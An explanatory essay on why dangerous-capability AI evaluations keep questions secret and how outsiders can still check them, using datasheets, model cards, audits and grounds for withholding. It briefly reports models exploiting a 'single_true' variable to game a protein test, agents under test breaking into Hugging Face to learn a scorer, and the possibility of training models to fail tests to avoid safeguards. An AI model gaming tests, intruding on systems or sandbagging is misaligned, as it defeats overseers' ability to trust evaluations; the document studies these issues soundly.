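# Secret test content in dangerous AI capability evaluations, and how outsiders can check what the tests show

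## Dangerous capability tests and the claims made from them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Most of the argument about such tests concerns chemical and biological weapons, for example whether a chatbot could guide someone without laboratory training through making a known pathogen, or help a trained team design a new one. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also run them, as do independent groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The developer then publishes results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which comes out with the model.

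Several developers have policies that require stronger safeguards for models that reach a stated level of capability, so test results can determine which safeguards a model gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the company's flagship model "High" for biology and chemistry, and the company keeps the matching safeguards in place. Readers of the card can see the rating and the scores behind it, but not most of the questions. Developers usually give two reasons for keeping questions private. The first is that the questions could help someone do harm, as when a question about repairing a failed step in growing a dangerous virus helps someone stuck at that step. The second is that published questions end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. The public therefore has to trust that the test measures what the developer believes it measures.

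In a benchmark, the model answers a fixed set of questions and receives a score. In red-teaming, experts question the model by hand and judge how far its help would get them. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model against people who have only the internet. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, according to Ho and Berg (2025), *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Some conclusions rely on expert judgement instead, including Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon. The external *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. Benchmarks are easier to break into parts than expert judgement, because each part exists as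 a separate object.

### One test from end to end

Suppose a scientist who wants to test laboratory troubleshooting writes this harmless question:

> A student purifies DNA from baker's yeast with a commercial kit. The DNA should stick to a small filter while a wash solution rinses everything else away, and then come off in water. She follows the printed steps, using a new bottle of wash solution, but ends up with almost no DNA. What probably went wrong, and how could she check?

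The wash solution comes as a concentrate, and the user has to add ethanol to a new bottle. Without the ethanol, the DNA comes off the filter during the wash and goes out with the waste. The user can check whether this happened by testing the waste for DNA.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, one of the four tests behind Astra's High rating, has 156 questions of roughly this type about real biological protocols. It starts, as any such test should, from a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, how, and where an AI model would help. For OpenAI, the High level means that a model gives meaningful assistance to "novice" actors in creating known severe threats. The company hypothesises that novices get stuck mainly on laboratory skill, above all troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga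 and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives a much more specific example of a threat description, in which a small group with about $15,000, none with more than an undergraduate science degree, tries to synthesise an agent on the US government's list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

The word "help" in a threat model also needs a point of comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as the increase in an adversary's capability over what that person could achieve with other public tools, such as a search engine or a community forum. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) By this definition, the yeast question would be a poor test of uplift, because kit manuals print the answer and a student could find it in a minute.

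OpenAI wanted test questions whose answers are nowhere online, so it had scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and microbiology write down protocols they had used in their own laboratories. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change several steps. For each of 52 protocols, the scientist then wrote three questions, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Other experts reviewed the set.

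Each item needs an answer key, or a rubric if the answer is free text. A rubric for the yeast question might give one point for the missing ethanol and one for testing the waste. If a model replies that the DNA "was lost in the wash because the solution was not prepared properly", a strict rubric would refuse the point, while a loose one would accept a lucky guess. Over a whole test, that choice changes the score. Human experts are slow and expensive graders, so testers often use an autograder, which is an AI model that marks another model's answers. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the grading model and state how often it agrees with human graders, partly because researchers have found autograders that recognise answers from their own model family and mark them generously. OpenAI's four-paragraph account of TroubleshootingBench in the Astra card contains no sample question,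 rubric or description of the grader.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and removal of safeguards that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a raw score counts a refusal as a failure. OpenAI reports both a raw score and an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio leaves refused questions out and scores the rest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions that SecureBio built, Astra's raw score was 55.78% and OpenAI's upper bound was 63.11%, while SecureBio got 57.8% with a pre-release version. The methods gave similar results there, but they can differ more when a model refuses more often. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its other tests. At 90%, SecureBio's score is based on only a tenth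 of the questions.

A score of 48% means little without a baseline, the score of a comparison group on the same test. OpenAI gave TroubleshootingBench to 12 experts with doctorates and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-highest score, so one more strong or weak recruit could have shifted it. The table lists the four tests behind the High rating.

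| Test | Questions | Comparison group | Threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio's test) | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' most common answer | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
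| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. On raw scores it would be above on two, because it passes the tacit-knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI concludes from these results that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and adds that studies of people working in real laboratories may change this conclusion. Other developers use a different comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with models that anyone can already download and concludes that it adds nothing material to biological-weapons capability.

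### Validity claims

A validity claim asserts that a test score supports a stated conclusion about a real-world ability or risk. For example, a validity claim might assert that Astra's score of 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench supports the conclusion that Astra could give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. Much of the claim's strength depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists use the term in the same way for tests of people.

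A score can be correct while the conclusion drawn from it is false. A model might correctly answer the yeast question and a hundred like it, with a correct answer key, no grading mistakes and no leaked items. The developer might then conclude that a novice with this model could get past the failures that stop novices. But the scientist who wrote the question knew the answer, so she mentioned the new bottle. A real novice sees an empty tube and has no idea that the bottle matters. He tells the model that he followed the steps and got no DNA, and it gives him a list of fifteen possible causes. Perhaps the hard part was noticing the relevant detail, which the question already included.

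Ho and Berg find a similar weakness in ProtocolQA, a benchmark that asks models to find artificial errors inserted into published protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol. They also mention hands-on skill, which written questions cannot test, though they suspect that sceptics overstate its importance. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, make the more basic point that someone with a competent plan may still be unable to carry it out, because that takes equipment and time as well as knowledge.

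There is some evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and real-world threat. GPT-4 answered 60–75% of the questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons, while several studies of a range of models found no significant advantage for people who had a model over people who had only the internet. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites the two findings together as a reason to doubt that benchmark scores carry over to real threats. I would not rely heavily on this evidence for current systems. Pannu and colleagues warned that the two earliest of those studies were small and could not predict what later models would do. A few developers now acknowledge the limits of benchmark scores in their own reports. Beam's developer gives scores on the chemistry part of WMDP, then adds that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate "operational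 chemical-weapons capability". *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes that every benchmark come with a statement of the construct it measures and what it leaves out.

Sometimes the test setup is flawed. OpenAI used to give its models sets of five candidate proteins and ask which ones bind to a target. Exactly one in each set did, but the models were not supposed to know that the number was always one. Some interim versions worked it out from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". Staff found this by reading the transcripts, and nobody could have found it from the scores. OpenAI has since retired the test.

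These tests are still useful, because some conclusions need less evidence than others. Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a strong result is ambiguous. Someone who cannot diagnose the yeast failure on paper, even when given the clue, is unlikely to do better in a laboratory. Similarly, in McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, a score below that of novices is strong evidence against the dangerous ability, while a score above it only calls for more testing. "We cannot rule this out" is therefore much easier to support than "the model can do this". Despite their doubts, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening safeguards for Claude Opus 4 based on the weaker claim. A low score is reassuring, however, only if the testers brought out what the model can do.

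### Information hazards, and what stays closed

The usual argument for secrecy relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The clearest example is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. If the invented question were about such a pathogen instead of baker's yeast, its answer key would contain a small piece of usable advice.

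An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. An attacker has to search among an enormous number of possible routes to harm, so a publication that singles out the promising ones shortens the search. A developer that published no test questions might still create an attention hazard by publishing a chart of the exact steps in weapon-making where its model beats experts. Bostrom notes that concealment can also create one, since an adversary who sees someone trying hard to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

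Developers commonly keep five things closed:

- the items
- the answer keys
- the rubrics
- the transcripts of the model's answers
- the unsafeguarded model, a version without the training to refuse (often called "helpful-only")

Developers commonly publish a test's name, a score and a sentence of interpretation. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) names its private biological tests alongside the public ones and describes one group as covering "workflows that directly map to harmful biological agents" or deliberate stand-ins for them. It also lists construct validity among the limitations of the whole set. Anthropic summarizes its conclusion on Claude Opus 5 by saying that it treats the model as having "CB-1 capabilities", which concern known weapons, but not "CB-2 capabilities", which concern novel ones. OpenAI's card, which gives the numbers of questions and experts, is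 more detailed than most.

### Two research traditions

AI safety researchers and the biosecurity specialists who work with them study how very capable models could contribute to large-scale harm, through misuse or loss of human control. They ask developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to decide in advance which results would trigger stronger safeguards. Pannu and colleagues, for example, argue that biological evaluations should concentrate on work that could start a pandemic, because there may be little chance of stopping one afterwards. Researchers in this tradition tend to accept that some test content should never be public.

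Researchers in AI ethics study how automated systems affect people, including who appears in the training data and on what terms, whom a system serves badly, and who gets a say. They ask for documented datasets, open methods and outside audits because companies have reasons to describe their own products favorably. The model report grew out of one result of this work, the "model card", a short standard description of a model and its performance that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019.

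Many researchers belong to both traditions, and may want a dataset documented but a pathogen protocol kept secret. Of the eight people who wrote STREAM, six came from organisations that work on biosecurity or on AI safety and governance, one came from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and one was independent. One of the eight, Rishi Bommasani, had earlier proposed that developers publish their prompting methods and code along with their test results.

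## Documentation norms from AI ethics research applied to hazardous tests

Researchers in AI ethics began asking for better documentation in the late 2010s, after commercial systems failed on people their builders had not tested them on. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, studied three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites this case among its reasons for proposing that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the one that comes with a capacitor and lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

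A test for an AI model is a dataset, so the datasheet proposal covers it. But Gebru and colleagues did not write the proposal with weapons in mind, and one of their aims looks alarming for a biological test. They hope that researchers who cannot get a dataset can use its datasheet to reconstruct it.

### A datasheet for a closed test

Suppose an evaluator has a closed test of 200 questions like the yeast question, except that each describes failed work with a dangerous virus. Thirty virologists wrote the questions and rubrics, partly from experience and partly from published papers. The January 2020 version of the datasheet has 53 questions in seven groups, which follow the stages of a dataset's life. The evaluator can skip the 11 that deal with datasets about people, such as whether the subjects consented, but the other 42 apply.

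The questions on motivation cover who made the dataset, why, and who paid for it. The evaluator can name itself and its funder without risk. It can also safely state a broad purpose, such as finding out whether a model helps novices with hands-on virology. But naming the virus and the one step where amateurs usually fail would show them where to focus their efforts.

Composition is the largest group of questions, and most of them can be answered safely here. The test has 200 items, each a paragraph of text with a rubric, and the evaluator keeps 50 of them as a held-out set that no developer sees. The answers become risky as they get more specific. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the items represent some larger set. A complete reply would list the topics by frequency, which would show what thirty virologists consider important, but broad headings would be enough. They also ask whether the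 dataset relies on outside resources, which here are the papers the writers used. Those papers are all public, but together they form an expert-chosen reading list for work with the virus, so the evaluator should withhold the list.

The collection questions cover how and when the writers produced and checked the items, what this cost and what the writers were paid. Nearly all of this is safe to publish, and OpenAI has published some of it for TroubleshootingBench. The questions on cleaning and labelling are harder to answer publicly, because Gebru and colleagues ask for a link to the raw data, which here includes drafts that reviewers rejected as too dangerous to use.

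Under uses, the evaluator can list the model reports that cite the test and warn people not to train models on it. The questions about other possible uses should be answered too, since 200 expert questions with good answers would be decent training data for a model meant to help attackers. The distribution questions cover who gets copies, on what terms, and whether export controls apply. The last group, maintenance, covers contacts, updates and corrections. A log of corrections may be the most useful thing a closed test could publish. An entry such as "Item 41: rubric corrected, all scores since March recalculated" contains no virology, and it shows readers that somebody is still checking the test.

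| Group | Harmless to answer | Answer with details removed | Hazardous to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation (3 questions) | Creator; funder | Purpose, without the agent or the exact step | |
| Composition (12) | What an item is; number; format; missing information; links between items; held-out split; whether content is confidential; whether it is disturbing | Coverage of the field; how rubrics award points; known errors | Source documents behind the items |
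| Collection (7) | How writers produced and checked items; dates; procedures; cost; who took part and their pay | How the writers chose topics; outcome of the ethics or safety review | |
| Cleaning and labelling (3) | | What editors changed or removed; software, without embedded answers | Raw drafts |
| Uses (5) | Past uses; list of reports citing the test; known limits; uses to avoid | Other possible uses | |
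| Distribution (6) | Release date; licence; third-party rights; export controls | Who receives copies; how copies travel | |
| Maintenance (6) | Who maintains it; contact; update plans; old versions; how to contribute | Log of corrections | |
| **Total (42)** | **28** | **12** | **2** |

The sorting is a matter of judgement, and a cautious biosecurity reviewer would move some entries to the right. Even so, the evaluator could answer two-thirds of the questions in full and all but two of them in some form, partly because a datasheet describes a dataset without requiring anyone to print an item or an answer key.

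The count makes the closed test look better than it should, because the questions are not equally important. Coverage, rubrics and known errors bear most directly on whether the test measures the right ability, and they all fall in the middle column. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or demonstrate construct validity, although it may contain enough to reveal a lack of validity. The yeast question's main weakness, for example, was that the scientist knew the answer and so mentioned the new bottle. A reader could suspect that problem from the collection answers alone, since they would state that each writer first invents a mistake and then describes the result. But the datasheet would not reveal a wrong answer key unless the evaluator had already found the error.

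Letting others reconstruct the dataset is less dangerous than it sounds, because writing a similar test requires knowing how such experiments fail and how to rescue them, and a novice would not learn that from the datasheet. A team of virologists could write a second test and compare model scores on the two. The remaining danger lies in the topic list, which is why the table puts coverage in the middle column.

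An early draft by Gebru and colleagues put the legal and ethical questions in their own section, and product teams tended to avoid answering them. The researchers then spread those questions across the other sections. A blanket statement that a test is closed for security reasons makes it similarly easy to avoid questions, whereas a developer who goes through 42 questions one at a time has to find a reason for each gap. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that the datasheet already captures some security-relevant information and needs only a few more questions on the subject. For a closed test, an obvious one is how many people have read the items.

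An evaluator that filled in a datasheet but never published it would still get some of the benefit. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

### Model cards

A datasheet has no section for scores, human baselines or elicitation. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion document of one or two pages for the model itself. The document's nine sections cover basic details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats.

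The most distinctive recommendation in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is that developers break results down by groups of people, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. In one of its sample cards, version 1 of a program that scores how toxic online comments are performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. For a biological test, the equivalent would be to report scores by topic or by stage of work, but a fine enough breakdown would be an attention hazard. Developers could break scores down by type of reasoning instead, such as spotting a failed control or choosing the next experiment.

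Mitchell and colleagues accept that training data may be proprietary, and in that case ask for basic facts about its distribution. For evaluation, they want some datasets to be public so that other people can use them. A developer can technically meet this request by adding a public test such as WMDP to a set of private ones, even if its conclusion depends on the private ones. The minimum that Mitchell and colleagues set for proprietary training data seems a better guide to what developers should disclose about a secret test.

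"Model Cards for Model Reporting" notes that a model card is only as accurate as its creators are honest. It says that cards are unlikely to be standardised well enough soon to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or not, and that they should be used alongside other tools, such as third-party audits.

### Outside audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines how audits work in fields that have relied on them for decades, including accounting, food safety and nursing homes. Auditors usually call an audit first-party if a company audits its own products, second-party if a customer arranges it, and third-party if an ostensibly independent body carries it out. Raji and colleagues conclude that these labels matter less than the arrangements behind them. If the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls what happens afterwards, a third-party audit may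 work just like a self-audit.

Audits can go wrong in the choice of questions. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of a single assessment and included no independent test of its data or models. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped frame its auditors' questions. Who pays the auditors also affects the answers. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them.

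Raji and colleagues regard lack of access as the most significant weakness of AI auditing. Every audit system they surveyed in other fields gives auditors some confidential information, whereas researchers at New York University who studied Facebook's advertising from outside received a cease-and-desist letter. Raji and colleagues suggest mediated access as a compromise. In the face recognition test of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), companies run their models through a special interface that protects the models.

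HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to see its audit results. Raji and colleagues propose a register with at least a summary of every audit, and point to regulators that already disclose in part. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, publishes a summary of its evidence on a medical device after making its decision, with confidential material removed.

In most of these examples, the company's system is secret and the auditor supplies the questions. In a closed biological test, the questions are secret too. Outsiders can still use their own questions, as SecureBio does, but the public version of a model may refuse many of them, and only the developer can provide a version that doesn't refuse. Otherwise, outsiders must either sign a confidentiality agreement and read the developer's test, or trust the developer's account of it.

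*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveyed people who audit AI systems and found no settled meaning for the word "audit". Its catalogue, which it describes as the first comprehensive scan of the field, lists 438 individuals and 189 organisations. Without agreed standards, a company's statement that someone has audited its product is hard to verify, and it may do harm by reassuring people. The same goes for a statement in a model report that outside experts reviewed the test. According to a summary by Digital Government Hub, the survey found a consensus in favour of mandatory independent audits and public disclosure of the results.

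### The case for openness

The best argument for publishing a test is that outsiders can find errors the testers missed. No vendor had asked Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, to examine its product when she discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. Gender Shades, the study she published with Gebru, then exposed a gap in NIST's work. NIST did not sell face recognition and knew how to run a test, but in years of regularly testing these products it had not measured how errors differed between demographic groups. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

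A test's owner chooses reviewers according to some idea of what might be wrong, so the errors that survive are the ones this idea leaves out. Hiring better reviewers therefore doesn't solve the problem. The rubric for the yeast question, for example, gives a point for the missing ethanol. A technician who handles yeast every day might object that yeast cells have tough walls, and that a bad batch of the enzyme that breaks them open would also leave the student with almost no DNA. This sensible answer would be marked wrong under the rubric. The scientist who wrote the rubric and the colleagues who reviewed it may never have had a bad batch.

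Test owners may also have reasons not to look hard for flaws in their tests. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In a dangerous capability test, an overly strict rubric lowers the score, which can spare the developer the cost of stronger safeguards.

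This argument is strong, but the history behind it supports giving system access to outsiders whom nobody selected more than it supports publishing test questions. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need anyone else's test, because they assembled their own photographs and ran them through products that anyone could use. Their success is weaker evidence about whether NIST should have published its images.

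Biology also differs in who can check the tests. By some estimates, about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make use of dangerous biological information. Most people who could spot an error in a hard virology question are probably in or close to this group, and they would learn little from reading the question. The people it might help could rarely tell whether its answer key was right. Opening a test to a few hundred qualified readers, including many whom the owner would not have picked, might therefore provide much of the benefit of publishing it. It would still miss the occasional reader from outside the field, and Buolamwini's example shows that such readers matter.

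### What the ethics literature makes of the evidence on biorisk

The estimate of 30,000 appears in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) published in the same conference series as the earlier model card paper. They applied the field's usual standards to the claim that AI raises biological risk, checking whether the threat models were sound and the methods for testing them robust.

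One threat model is that chatbots help people to find information and plan an attack. Peppin and colleagues found four published studies of it:

- In the earliest, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The study had no comparison group with only the internet.
- RAND, a research organisation, compared teams drawn from 45 people and found no statistically significant advantage for those with a chatbot. It did not name the model.
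- OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and also found no statistically significant advantage.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but gave neither the number of participants nor their expertise, and left it unclear whether the difference was statistically significant.

One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. The other threat model concerns specialised tools, such as programs that predict or design proteins, which might help someone create a new toxin or pathogen. Peppin and colleagues found that these tools still fail in unexpected ways and need expert users, and they found no known case of misuse that led to real-world harm. They conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but add that it would be irresponsible to read this as dismissing the risk. They recommend that researchers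 study the whole chain from intention to release and pay more attention to models built specifically for biology.

The conclusion is slightly stronger than the four studies support, since studies this small can easily miss a real effect. The summary of the studies also describes every comparison with the internet as finding a non-significant increase, although its entry for Anthropic lists the significance as unclear. The first page discloses that several of the researchers, including Peppin, worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which build language models. The review is also out of date on capability. The newest models it discusses are OpenAI's deep research and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI has since rated Astra "High" for biology.

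Its complaint about missing information has held up better. Those studies did not always report the number of participants, their qualifications or the name of the model, though none of these details would help anyone build a weapon.

### Evaluation Cards

By 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets inside their product teams. Many other templates followed, including STREAM for chemical and biological tests. Templates depend on people filling them in, and Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that few evaluators have historically done so. Their system collects existing records automatically, partly with a language model, and combines them into one card for each result. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed datasheets, did not want them automated, because much of the point was to make creators stop and think.

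Ghosh and colleagues derived the fields from 52 papers and interviews, then applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 reported results (101,955 in the paper's main text). Each card shows whether a reader has enough information to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The missing setting is usually the limit on the length of the model's answer or the "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary from run to run. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of these settings, and the developers supplied none.

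The typical benchmark has three of its 28 documentation fields filled in, or 10.7%. That figure probably overstates how much documentation is missing, because Ghosh and colleagues had a matching record from their main source of benchmark descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. An empty field can therefore mean that the software failed to find documentation that exists. The system also checks only whether information is present, not how good it is, so a benchmark with every field filled in could still be a poor test.

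Hazard explains very little of the missing documentation. The corpus comes from the public record, mostly leaderboards and shared result files, and disclosing a model's temperature setting would reveal no virology. If the owner of a closed biological test published the 28 harmless datasheet answers, the test would be better documented than many that anyone can download.

Closed tests are especially hard to repeat, because nobody can produce a second score unless the owner allows it. In the corpus, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Astra has a second score on the Virology Capabilities Test because SecureBio, which built the test, also ran it.

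## Grounds for withholding test content, in practice and in law

Test owners withhold questions and answer keys deliberately, and often give several reasons. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian government institute's case for "maximum transparency". Under that approach, evaluators would still withhold chemical, biological and cyber datasets to avoid misuse and contamination. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an association of AI developers, recommends that developers keep private any data they use to make a model better at a biology benchmark, citing "misuse risks, proprietary concerns, and attention hazards".

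The four grounds for secrecy are information hazard, contamination and gaming, commercial secrecy, and state classification. Each concerns a different harm. An owner who cites them together gets the longest protection that any one of them justifies, applied to every part of the test.

### What each ground protects

With an information hazard, the harm falls on the public. If the student in the yeast question were growing a dangerous virus instead, this ground would justify withholding the question, the rubric and any transcript in which a model without safeguards answers correctly. The content has to stay secret for as long as the advice is useful to an attacker. In most of biology that means indefinitely, because the same fix will still work on the same virus in twenty years. The owner can't undo a leak by deleting the file, because the people who read it still know the advice.

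Some hazards are temporary because they come from a fault in a model that its developer can fix. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when a test reveals a way to get dangerous answers from a particular model, the people who know about it could share it more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Contamination and gaming make test results less reliable. Contamination occurs when test content gets into a model's training data, which lets the model answer from memory. Gaming starts when the developer or the model learns how the scoring works and can aim for a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation nonprofit METR reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the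 test's scorer worked. Test owners therefore have to keep the answer key from the model as well as from its developer.

The need to keep a test valid is a ground for withholding items, answer keys and rubrics on any subject, including baker's yeast. It lasts only while the item is in use, so the owner could publish a yeast question as soon as it was permanently retired. If a question leaks and the owner notices, replacing it makes the test work again, though this costs some money when virologists write the questions. SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests, which are unique runs of characters that make a leaked file easy to find. It also compares scores on shared items with scores on a held-out set.

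Leaked test questions usually raise scores. On an ordinary benchmark, this makes the developer's model look better than it is, but on a dangerous capability test it leads to stronger safeguards than the model needs, which is the safer mistake. A developer with the questions could also train a model to fail or refuse them, and the low score would let the developer avoid the safeguards. A test owner who worries about gaming therefore has more reason to keep the questions from the developer than from the public.

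Commercial secrecy protects the owner of a private test from competitors, who could otherwise get for free what the owner paid to build. Competitors may also learn from elicitation details how a developer trains or prompts its models. This ground for withholding covers bespoke tests and methods for as long as rivals would gain from them, which in this industry may not be very long. A reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement, and the owner can claim damages if the reviewer breaks it, because money can make up for a commercial loss. Commercial secrecy is therefore a fair reason not to publish a test, but a poor reason to refuse a reviewer. SecureBio accepts protected intellectual property as a ground for withholding and lets developers point out confidential business information in its draft reports, but it does not let them remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable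 finding.

Under state classification, a government decides what to withhold, and the developer cannot waive that decision. The government might classify a question written with help from a weapons laboratory, or it might classify the result. In the United States, officials normally set a declassification date when they classify information, with exceptions for information that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Leaking classified information is a crime, and only people with a security clearance may read it, so even an excellent virologist cannot review the test without one. Plenty of classified information is harmless, and a virologist can write a dangerous question that no government has classified. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, which is close to SecureBio's rule for developers.

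When a developer writes a question about a dangerous virus for a private test, contamination, commercial interest and hazard may all be grounds for withholding it. If the developer later removes the question from the test, contamination is no longer a reason to keep it secret. If a competitor publishes a better test, most of the commercial reason goes too. After both changes, the developer has to justify any continued secrecy by the hazard, which remains.

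### Testing the hazard ground

The case for secrecy mostly concerns the full set of questions and its rubrics, because a single question reveals little. Two hundred troubleshooting questions about one virus would amount to a manual by people who have grown it, and the choice of topics would show where the work usually goes wrong. If an attacker asked a chatbot about a failed step, it might list fifteen possible causes to try one at a time, whereas the answer key gives the right cause, identified by an expert.

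Withholding a harmless test question is also easier to correct than publishing a harmful one, which can't be taken back. The Forum advises developers to share more widely only when they have "high confidence" that doing so will create no hazard. That is sensible when the decision is first made, but it relies on somebody reviewing the decision later, and an owner who has closed a test has little reason to do so.

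Critics of secrecy point out that much test content, such as the protocols in ProtocolQA, comes from published papers. This objection is weaker for OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, whose writers set out to use unpublished procedures. It also applies less to an expert's selection of items than to the individual items. A test's owner could accept the objection and publish the items that only restate a paper, while keeping the other items and the list of topics secret.

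Secrecy also hides weak tests. If the rubric for the virus question were wrong, or the answer were in the first paragraph of a standard manual, publication would embarrass the test's owner. The owner could cite safety as the reason for withholding the test, just as the owner of an excellent and dangerous test would, and an outsider told only that it was "withheld for safety" couldn't tell which kind it was.

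Outsiders can see how much else is missing. Under the Forum's own guidance, the research question, the type of test, the background of any human participants, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations belong in the public category. For a benchmark, the guidance also asks for one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. OpenAI is a founding member of the Forum, but its account of TroubleshootingBench in the Astra card has no example question. Hazard hardly explains the omission, since the hazardous details could have been removed. The omission doesn't show that the test is weak, but it does suggest that OpenAI had some other reason for withholding an example, or no particular reason.

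The Forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because if the model can't help an attacker, published details of the test are less likely to help one either. Transcripts of a model giving bad advice about a virus are indeed fairly harmless, as is an account of the prompting that failed to bring out anything better. But the answer key is dangerous whatever the model scored, because it contains good advice written by virologists.

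Hidden flaws nevertheless matter most when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because an overly strict rubric or poor elicitation can make a capable model score low. Outsiders could look for both faults in transcripts and elicitation details, which are also the parts the developer can most safely release after a low score.

### How SecureBio decides what is hazardous

Most test owners don't say how they decide that a question is too dangerous to publish, but SecureBio does, at least in outline. It withholds material as hazardous if the material falls within the "refusal set" of its BioTIER benchmark, or if consultation with people from universities, civil society and governments leads to that conclusion.

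SecureBio built BioTIER for a different purpose, which was to find out whether AI models refuse dangerous questions about biology and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorate-level expertise wrote by hand and then approved by consensus over three rounds. The prompts fall into three groups:

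- 249 cover the highest-risk information, which a model should refuse to give anyone.
- 149 cover research that could be misused, which a model should refuse to the general public but provide to verified researchers.
- 144 cover ordinary biology, including harmless questions that come close to dangerous ones, and a model should always answer them.

The refusal set is the 398 prompts in the first two groups. Under its rule, SecureBio could publish the yeast question because it is plainly ordinary biology. The same question about growing a dangerous virus would presumably match something in the refusal set, so SecureBio would withhold it.

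Using a benchmark this way has an advantage, because SecureBio drew the line before it knew which of its own test questions would fall on which side. The same line also applies to both chatbot answers and publication. If a question is safe enough for a public chatbot to answer, then publishing the question with its answer can't be very dangerous, and an evaluator who disagrees needs to explain why.

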